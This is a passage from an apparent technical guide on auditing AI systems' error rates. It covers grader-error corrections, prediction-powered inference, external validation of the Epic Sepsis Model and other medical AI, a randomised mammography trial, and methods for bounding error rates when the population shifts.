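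Luettgau and colleagues answer this common criticism by arguing that a prior at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it. They recommend mildly informative priors and checks on what those priors imply. But even a mild prior can be unsuitable for an audit. In their first worked example, the prior for the overall mean puts 95% of its weight on success rates between about 12% and 88%. Software with a 2% error rate succeeds 98% of the time, which is outside that range, so an auditor who used the same prior for 15 claims would bias the estimated error rate upwards.

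An auditor also has to check how the overall figure weights different kinds of question. In the same example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two subjects' scores, which the paper treats as an advantage. That may be true for a general measure of ability, but neither figure predicts success in use unless its weights match the work the system will do.

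### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All of this assumed that officers mark every result correctly. Their time is the main cost of the audit, so the auditor may want a language model to do the marking. Suppose this grader catches 90% of the software's errors and clears 97% of its correct results, which means it raises a false alarm on the other 3%. If the true error rate is e, the grader will report

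observed rate = 0.90 × e + 0.03 × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

e = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

An observed error rate of 5% implies a true rate of (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or 2.3%. In 1,000 results, the software would make 23 errors, and the grader would catch about 21 of them. The grader would also wrongly flag 29 of the 977 correct results, so more than half of the errors in the report would be grading mistakes.

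The estimated true error rate depends heavily on the grader's false alarm rate. If the grader clears 98% of correct results instead of 97%, the same observed error rate of 5% implies a true rate of 3.4%. If it clears 95%, the implied rate is zero. The auditor therefore needs to know the grader's accuracy very precisely, and can measure it only on claims that officers have also marked. Suppose the officers confirm 200 correct results and the grader flags 6 of them. The estimated false alarm rate is 3%, but the exact interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. With a false alarm rate of 1.1%, the true error rate would be 4.4%, and with 6.4% the formula gives a negative number.

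Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. In the auditor's terms, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + e² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/b] ÷ (s − f)²

o is the observed error rate among n machine-marked results, s is the catch rate measured on known errors (a of them), and f is the false alarm rate measured on known correct results (b of them). Machine marking takes little effort, so n can be large enough to make the first term tiny. When errors are rare, the second term is also tiny because it contains e². The last term remains, and only more human marking of correct results can reduce it.

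The auditor might therefore do better to ignore the grader and count the errors the officers find. Lee and colleagues work out when. If the grader is equally accurate on errors and correct results, with accuracy q, and machine marking is unlimited, the correction beats human marking alone only if

e(1 − e) > q(1 − q) ÷ (2q − 1)²

For a grader with 97% accuracy, this requires the software to err on more than 3.4% of claims. If the software errs on 2%, the grader must be about 98.2% accurate. Roughly, the grader has to be wrong less often than the software it marks. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on human votes between chatbot answers, and none met the condition, though one did on an easier benchmark.

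If the developer replaces version 4.2 of the benefits software, the auditor should check the grader again on the new version's results, because the grader's accuracy may change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used biology questions to test reusing a grader's measured accuracy across models. For one judge, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. The correction divides by this difference, so using one model's value for another can cause a very large bias. In one comparison, sharing the calibration made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

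### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human marks with many machine marks. It doesn't estimate the grader's catch rate and false alarm rate separately. It measures how much the grader's overall count is off on a random sample that humans have also marked, and subtracts the difference:

estimate = machine rate on the unchecked claims − (machine rate − human rate) on the checked claims

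Suppose officers mark 400 random claims and find 8 errors (2%). The grader flags 19 of the same claims (4.75%), of which 7 are errors and 12 are correct results. It then marks another 4,000 claims that officers don't mark, and flags 200 (5%). The estimated error rate is 5% − (4.75% − 2%), or 2.25%.

This removes the bias, but the grader's mistakes still add noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the machine marks a weight, λ:

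estimate = human rate + λ × (machine rate on the unchecked claims − machine rate on the checked claims)

With λ = 0 the auditor uses only the officers' marks, and λ = 1 gives the plain method. The best weight depends on how closely the machine's marks track the officers', and is about 0.33 in this example. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine's marks are biased.

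| Method | Estimated error rate | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 4,000 claims, uncorrected | 5.00% | 0.34 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Officers alone, 400 claims | 2.00% | 0.70 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.30% | 1.13 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.25% | 0.96 points |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | 2.08% | 0.59 points |

The grader agreed with the officers on 387 of the 400 claims, almost 97%, but its marks gave more than twice the error rate that the officers' marks did. This is why Arawjo advises against using raw machine marks just because agreement is high. Adding 4,000 machine marks also made the estimate less precise than the officers' marks alone under both the Rogan-Gladen correction and the plain method. Only the weighted version improved precision, by a modest amount equivalent to the officers marking about 560 claims instead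 of 400. The squared correlation between human and machine marks is 0.31 here. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, it should be at least 0.4 for the extra work to be worthwhile, and a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same order on real data. It estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other chatbots, using a random 10% of the human votes and AI judgements for the rest. In several of the comparisons, 90% intervals from the AI judgements alone never contained the true figure in 1,000 random splits. The weighted method's intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. The judges in that study were weak, however. In a different collection of chatbot comparisons, *Do More Predictions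 Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters only 68.34% of the time.

The method's main assumption is that the checked claims are a random sample of the same population as the unchecked ones. If officers check only the claims the grader flagged, or the ones that look odd, the correction will be wrong. Using old marks can also make it wrong. When Lee and colleagues simulated human-marked and machine-marked sets with different true success rates, prediction-powered inference became biased. The Rogan-Gladen correction did not, because it needs only the grader's catch rate and false alarm rate to be the same in both sets. Fiedler's biology example shows that these rates can differ too. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications to AI evaluation also assume a sampling plan that does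 not depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

The standard intervals for prediction-powered inference rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is weak when a sample contains only 8 errors. Arawjo's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human marks, but even 400 marks with only 8 errors among them can be too few for a decision near the limit. The benefits auditor would do better to base the pass or fail on the exact interval from the officers' 400 marks, and to use the machine marks to find claims that deserve a closer look.

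## How far error rates have moved between test and use

The best evidence on the gap between test and use comes from medicine, because hospitals often find out later whether a prediction was right. Some systems did as well on new patients as in their developers' tests, while others did no better than chance. The reasons are hard to identify because the patients, the routines and the definition of an error usually all change at once when a system moves to a new hospital.

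### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. With a sample that large, the sampling error in Epic's results was tiny.

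Epic reported that the model had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every patient with sepsis above every patient without it gives an AUC of 1. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre, which found an AUC of 0.63.

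A hospital also has to choose the score at which the model alerts staff. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, and about 88% of them were false. Counting missed cases and false alerts together, the model was wrong in about 20% of hospitalisations. A model that never raised an alert would have been wrong in fewer than 7%, which is one reason researchers in this field rarely use the overall error rate.

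Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model would have flagged and whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit, but at this threshold it amounts to one such patient for every 38 alerts.

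The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He did not think Epic had erred in its analysis, but considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically useful.

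Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much timing alone can affect a model's measured performance. Across 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, they kept the hospital, patients and clinical criteria for sepsis the same and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
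|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC fell by 0.40, at least twice the difference between Epic's figures and Michigan's. One likely reason is that antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The doctor learns nothing new from an alert at that point. The model also has less data early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09 between the second and third rows of the table, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The lack of early data therefore probably explains more than half of the fall in Epic's model,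 and the model's use of doctors' orders may explain the rest.

The sepsis model's measured performance depends about as much on the hospital as on the disputed definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition of sepsis at four health systems, and the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

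Either the definition or the hospital could explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. These results can't show how much each contributed, because both differed between the developer's evaluation and Michigan's.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at the same four health systems, which had all retrained it. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

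| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the developer's AUC was a good forecast, if anything a little low. The new version beat the old one at every site. It kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the evaluation counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

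But a hospital cannot predict how many mistakes to expect from a good AUC alone. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet four out of five of its alerts were false, mainly because only 1.8% of the patients in its test had sepsis. If the prevalence had shifted to Oregon's 6.4% and everything else had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

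As with the benefits software's "cannot decide" answers, the figures in the last column depend on how the cases left out are counted. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. Counting those patients as missed would lower the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%. Leaving them out is defensible, since a warning could hardly have come much earlier for them, but a hospital can't expect the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases.

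Retraining also gives each hospital a different configuration. Wong and colleagues could not say how well the model works without retraining, so a hospital that installs the model as delivered cannot use their results to predict how well it will perform.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing its scores to clinicians. For the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. That range is almost as wide as the range across the four health systems in the table.

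The mix of patients affected the AUC too. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and someone with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among emergency patients sick enough to be admitted. This may help explain the high AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical encounter lasted about five hours, compared with most of a day at Michigan and more than a day in Oregon.

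### Reviews of many medical systems

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of AI for medical images, published from 2015 to 2019. In 77 of them, they could directly compare results on the developers' own data with results from an outside institution. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less.

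These figures probably underestimate the gap. Researchers whose system fails at a second hospital may never publish the result, and Kelly and colleagues suspected this bias because so many of the published results were good. Most of the 535 studies did not test their systems at an outside institution.

A modest fall in accuracy can also be a large relative rise in errors. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* collects results for systems that detect Parkinson's disease. The error rates below are 100% minus the accuracy reported in the review.

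| What the system analyses | Error rate on the developers' data | Error rate on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans (MRI) | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Brain waves (EEG), first study | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Brain waves (EEG), second study | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Brain waves (EEG), third study | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Motor tasks such as handwriting, in a language left out of training | about 18% | about 35% to 62% |

In the third brain-wave study, accuracy fell only four points, from 99.4% to 95.3%, but the error rate rose almost eightfold. If the benefits software lost 6% of its accuracy in use, its error rate would rise from 2% to about 8%. The language result is an average over people with and without the disease, so its worst figure is worse than guessing.

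Some systems perform about as well on outside data as they did in testing. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of AI for a cancer of the eye, found three studies that tested their systems on outside data. The AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in the first and from 0.849 to 0.861 in the second, and fell from 0.885 to 0.880 in the third. In the second study, however, the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes poorly at the new site. A hospital that used that system to treat everyone above a predicted risk of, for example, 20% could still have made many more mistakes than one would expect from the AUC.

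The spread of results matters more to a buyer than the average. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* pools studies of AI that diagnoses lupus, an autoimmune disease. Systems tested only on their developers' data caught 92% of cases on average, and those tested on independent data caught 90%. These were different systems, so the two-point difference does not show how much a system's performance drops on independent data. The 95% prediction interval for the independent tests, the range where a new study's result should fall, runs from 32% to 99%. A hospital that relied on the 90% average could therefore end up with a system that misses about two cases in three.

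The way researchers build a second test set can also create an apparent drop in accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of image classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. A later analysis by Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the fall to how Recht's team chose the new photographs. The team had matched them to the old ones by how many people agreed with the label. With few votes per photograph, some got high agreement by chance, so the new photographs were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. An auditor who finds a higher error rate on new cases should therefore check how people selected and labelled them before attributing the increase to the system.

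### Members of the public using a chatbot

In all these tests the system received its input in the form its developers expected. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when ordinary people supply the input and interpret the answer. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and four others listed the relevant conditions for each. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

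When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models on the same scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5%, so the error rate rose from about 5% to more than 65%. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and was better at naming conditions.

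Accuracy fell at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, mostly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never gave the rest. Second, even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. They had reason to be unsure, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

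The models could also give inconsistent answers. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real participants.

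The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The figures are therefore a poor forecast for a chatbot released today, but they are strong evidence that an audit has to include users if they affect the result. The benefits software reads complete claim files, so the first loss doesn't affect its audit. If the agency let claimants describe their circumstances in a chat window instead, the audited 2% would no longer apply.

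### A trial in the setting of use

A trial in Swedish breast cancer screening measured the combined performance of an AI system and the radiologists using it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

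The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. The follow-up matters because a test on old mammograms can count a cancer as missed only if someone eventually found it.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
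| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was mainly designed to show that AI did not make screening much worse. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. They found 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the whole range was within that limit. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes no change. It gave better evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

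These results are a better guide to real use than a test on stored images because the women were ordinary participants in a screening programme and the radiologists used the AI in their normal work. Random assignment also made the two groups alike, so an unusual population or a change in equipment would have affected both. But the trial measured the performance of radiologists with AI, and the AI's own error rate could be quite different.

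Another screening programme can expect similar results only if its conditions are similar. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A clinic with newly trained radiologists might get less benefit, or might rely on the AI too much. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the AI worked equally well across those groups. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praises the real-world setting but raises the same limits.

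This kind of evidence takes years and many participants to gather. The trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its full results in January 2026. Despite its size, it recorded only 175 interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without), so the confidence interval is wide.

Results from Denmark and Germany suggest that the benefit carries over, though not always in the same form. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark's national programme, and that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. False positives also fell by about a third in Denmark, from 2.39% to 1.63%, but hardly changed in Sweden.

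## Adjusting and bounding the estimate for a different population

The benefits auditor has measured the software's error rate on last year's claims, but the agency needs the rate for next year's. The auditor can estimate it from the old results by assuming something about how the two populations differ. A strong assumption gives a single figure, which may be badly wrong if the assumption is false, while a weak one gives a range, which may be too wide to show whether the software meets the 5% limit.

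### Reweighting the test cases

Suppose the software errs on 2% of routine claims and 10% of complex ones. Four-fifths of the audited claims were routine, but the agency expects only half of next year's to be. The overall error rates are

audit: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

next year: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

The calculation assumes a covariate shift, so the software must still err on 2% of routine claims and 10% of complex ones next year.

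Importance weighting is the same calculation done claim by claim. Each audited claim is weighted by its kind's share of the new population divided by that kind's share of the test set. Routine claims get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and complex ones 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. If the auditor found 8 errors among 400 routine claims and 10 among 100 complex ones, the weighted number of errors is 8 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5 = 30, and the estimated error rate for the new population is 30 ÷ 500 = 6%.

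This estimate is less precise than one from 500 new claims, because a fifth of the test set now determines half of the result. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

which is 500² ÷ 781, or 320 claims. The rule ignores where the errors are, and here it is too optimistic. Complex claims have both the larger weights and the higher error rate, so the typical sampling error is 1.5 percentage points, about what 240 claims drawn from next year's mix would give. The loss gets much worse as the two mixes move apart. If only 10 of the 500 audited claims had been complex, each would have had a weight of 25, and the rule would give an effective sample size of 39.

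If the auditor tested no complex claims, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, and no formula can supply the missing error rate. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that wants to know how a model will perform in intensive care but has data only from its emergency department. Some events happen only in intensive care, so reweighting the emergency patients cannot represent them.

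Real claim files differ in more ways than being routine or complex. An auditor can estimate weights for them by training a classifier to tell old files from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a file a 75% chance of being new, files like it are about three times as common in the new population, so its weight is 3. This method doesn't require the correct decisions on the new files, but the classifier's errors carry over into the weights.

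Evidence from social science casts doubt on the basic assumption. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments on 25 hypotheses. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The prediction intervals missed the results too often, even though the sites had followed the same procedures as closely as they could. The paper also cites an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' recorded traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. These studies estimated the effects of treatments, not the error rates of AI systems, but the auditor has the same problem because two claimants with the same recorded traits may send in very different files.

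### When the outcome becomes rarer

Adjusting for a prevalence shift requires weights based on the correct answer instead of the kind of claim. Suppose the agency also has a cruder program that flags claims as ineligible. It flags 80% of ineligible claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of eligible ones unflagged (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 claims when the ineligible share falls from 20% to 2%.

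| | 20% ineligible | 2% ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Eligible claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 10.2% |

The overall error rate improves because the program makes mistakes less often on eligible claims than on ineligible ones, and more of the claims are now eligible. But six out of seven flags are wrong. The agency could have a lower error rate by dropping the program and treating every claim as eligible, which would be wrong only 2% of the time.

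The auditor can calculate the right-hand column before the new claims arrive if sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the new prevalence is known. If the prevalence is unknown, the auditor can estimate it from the share of new claims that the program flags, using the Rogan-Gladen correction with the program in place of the grader. In the example, the program flags 11.4% of the new claims, so the estimated prevalence is (0.114 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 2%. As with the grader, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate is really 9% instead of 10%, the same share of flags implies a prevalence of 3.4%.

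### Bounds when the new mix is uncertain

The agency often can't forecast next year's mix but can say roughly how far it might move. The total variation distance between two mixes is the share of claims that would have to change kind to turn one mix into the other. A shift from 80% routine claims to 50% is a distance of 0.3.

This distance limits how much the error rate can change, just as it limited what a false declaration could hide. deVadoss proves the limit in a few lines. Let dⱼ be the change in the share of kind j, and pⱼ the error rate on that kind. The shares add up to 1 in both mixes, so the changes add up to zero, and subtracting the same number m from every error rate makes no difference:

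change in the overall rate = Σⱼ dⱼpⱼ = Σⱼ dⱼ(pⱼ − m)

Now choose m halfway between the highest and lowest error rates. No pⱼ is further from m than half the gap between them. The sizes of the changes dⱼ, ignoring their signs, add up to twice the total variation distance, because every claim that moves leaves one kind and joins another. The two factors of a half and two cancel, which leaves

largest change = total variation distance × (highest error rate − lowest error rate)

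For the move to an even mix, the limit is 0.3 × 8 points = 2.4 points, which equals the rise from 3.6% to 6%. With more than two kinds of claim, the true change is usually smaller than the limit, because not all of the shift is from the easiest kind to the hardest.

The agency can also use the formula to calculate how much the mix of claims can change before the error rate reaches the 5% failure limit. The audited rate of 3.6% is 1.4 points below the limit, and the error rates for the two kinds of claim are 8 points apart. The overall rate therefore stays under 5% if fewer than 17.5% of claims (1.4 ÷ 8) change kind, whichever way they move. But this treats 2% and 10% as the true rates. With 10 errors in 100 complex claims, the exact interval for their error rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, and at the upper end the software would already exceed the limit on the old mix.

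A kind of claim that the auditor never tested could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. Suppose such claims make up 5% of next year's total and the software errs on 2% of the rest. The overall rate then lies between

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 0% = 1.9%

and

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%

Testing more claims of the other kinds would not narrow this range. Whatever single figure the auditor reports, the true rate could differ from it by at least 2.5 points, which is half the untested share. deVadoss uses a matching result for decisions, that the worst-case loss from choosing wrongly is at least half the untested share, however precise the audit is on the claims it tests.

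The upper end is very pessimistic, since software that handles most claims well is unlikely to get every claim of a new kind wrong. It would have to get 62% of them wrong to exceed the agency's limit. The agency might reasonably dismiss that possibility if the new claims only use a slightly different form, but not if they are in a language the software can't read. Testing a small sample is better than guessing. If the auditor finds 30 claims of the missing kind and the software gets them all right, the exact upper bound on the error rate for that kind is 11.6%, and the top of the overall range falls from 6.9% to about 2.5%.

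### Worst-case evaluation

These bounds require someone to sort the claims into kinds beforehand, but the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues does not. The auditor chooses a proportion of the test cases, such as half, and the method finds the subset of that size on which the system does worst. It trains a separate model to predict how likely the system is to err on each case, selects the cases with the highest predictions, and corrects the result for that model's inaccuracy.

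The proportion limits how much a future population may differ from the test set. The error rate on the worst half is the highest possible for any population in which no kind of case is more than twice as common as in the test set. The results for the routine and complex claims are as follows.

| Proportion selected | How much more common any kind may become | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
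| 100% | No change | 3.6% |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 4.0% |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.2% |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 6.0% |
| 20% | 5 times | 10.0% |

With the same test results, the software meets the 5% limit when the proportion is 80% and exceeds it when the proportion is 50%. The auditor has to choose this proportion, which sets how far the population may differ from the test set. A worst-case error rate is therefore hard to interpret if the audit doesn't report the proportion, just as an average error rate is hard to interpret without the population.

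The auditor can also limit which features may shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how a model for diagnosing sepsis in emergency patients would perform if doctors ordered a certain laboratory test more or less often. They kept the mix of demographics and disease fixed, so the method could not lower the model's measured performance simply by selecting sicker or older patients.

The researchers checked their method against data from a second hospital. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. The ordering rate was also 23% in the worst 39% of the first hospital's cases, so the researchers used the model's accuracy on those cases to predict its accuracy at the second hospital. The actual accuracy there was close to the prediction and well within its 95% confidence interval, and only slightly worse than at the first hospital. This is one successful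 comparison between two hospitals in the same network, with similar patients, and it relied on knowing the second hospital's ordering rate.

The selected cases can be more useful than the worst-case figure. In this study, they showed that the model would do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, and a developer could warn buyers about this. But looking at a small proportion of cases requires a large test set, since the worst 20% of 400 claims is only 80. The model that predicts the errors may also underestimate a very high error rate in a small group.

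### Wasserstein audits

Reweighting and worst-case selection only change how much each tested case counts. A Wasserstein audit also covers cases that differ slightly from any in the test set. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is, roughly, the smallest average change to the cases that would turn one population into the other. The auditor picks a maximum distance and computes the worst result over all populations within that distance of the tested one.

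Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, apply this to gaps between groups, such as a difference in how often a classifier approves men and women, and not to the overall error rate. They let a person's features change but keep everyone's group and correct answer fixed. In the simplest version, no case may move further than the radius, so only cases near the classifier's decision boundary can switch from approval to refusal or back. This gives the limit

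worst-case gap ≤ measured gap + (share of cases within the radius of the boundary ÷ share of cases in the smaller group)

Suppose the measured gap in approvals is 3 points, the smaller group files 12.5% of claims, and 1% of all claims lie within the radius. The gap could then be as large as 3 + 1/0.125 = 11 points. If the radius included 2% of claims, the gap could be as large as 19 points. The same number of borderline claims raises this limit more when the group is smaller.

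In a test on applications for home equity credit, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 applications and used a radius of 0.01. The worst-case gap was usually above the true one, as it should be. The allowance for shift disappeared as the radius approached zero, but it can shrink slowly. Their theory implies that, with the kind of distance used in this test, making the radius ten times smaller makes the allowance only about five times smaller when some cases lie right at the boundary.

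The method needs a numerical score for each case and a sensible measure of distance between cases. Credit applications consist largely of numbers, so both are available. For a language model that reads scanned letters, the auditor would first have to decide how to measure the distance between two letters, and that choice would affect the result as much as the choice of radius.

An auditor cannot tell from the test set which radius is right. Jin and colleagues propose using the shift in recorded traits as a guide. In their replication studies, the shift that these traits could not explain was often no larger than the shift in the traits themselves, when both were measured on a suitable standardised scale. Prediction intervals based on this pattern contained the actual results about as often as they should. Worst-case intervals did too, but were much wider. An auditor could likewise measure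 how much claimants' ages and incomes have shifted, and assume that the shift they don't explain is no larger.

They found this pattern among sites that had the same goal and differed in many small, accidental ways, and they warn against relying on it elsewhere. The visible shift would be a poor guide if a new law changed the correct answers without changing the claimants, or if fraudsters deliberately made their files look normal.

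### Estimating accuracy without new answers

New claims usually arrive long before the correct decisions on them are known, so several methods try to estimate the error rate from the system's own confidence. The simplest uses the average confidence on the new claims as the expected accuracy, but models are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar cases.

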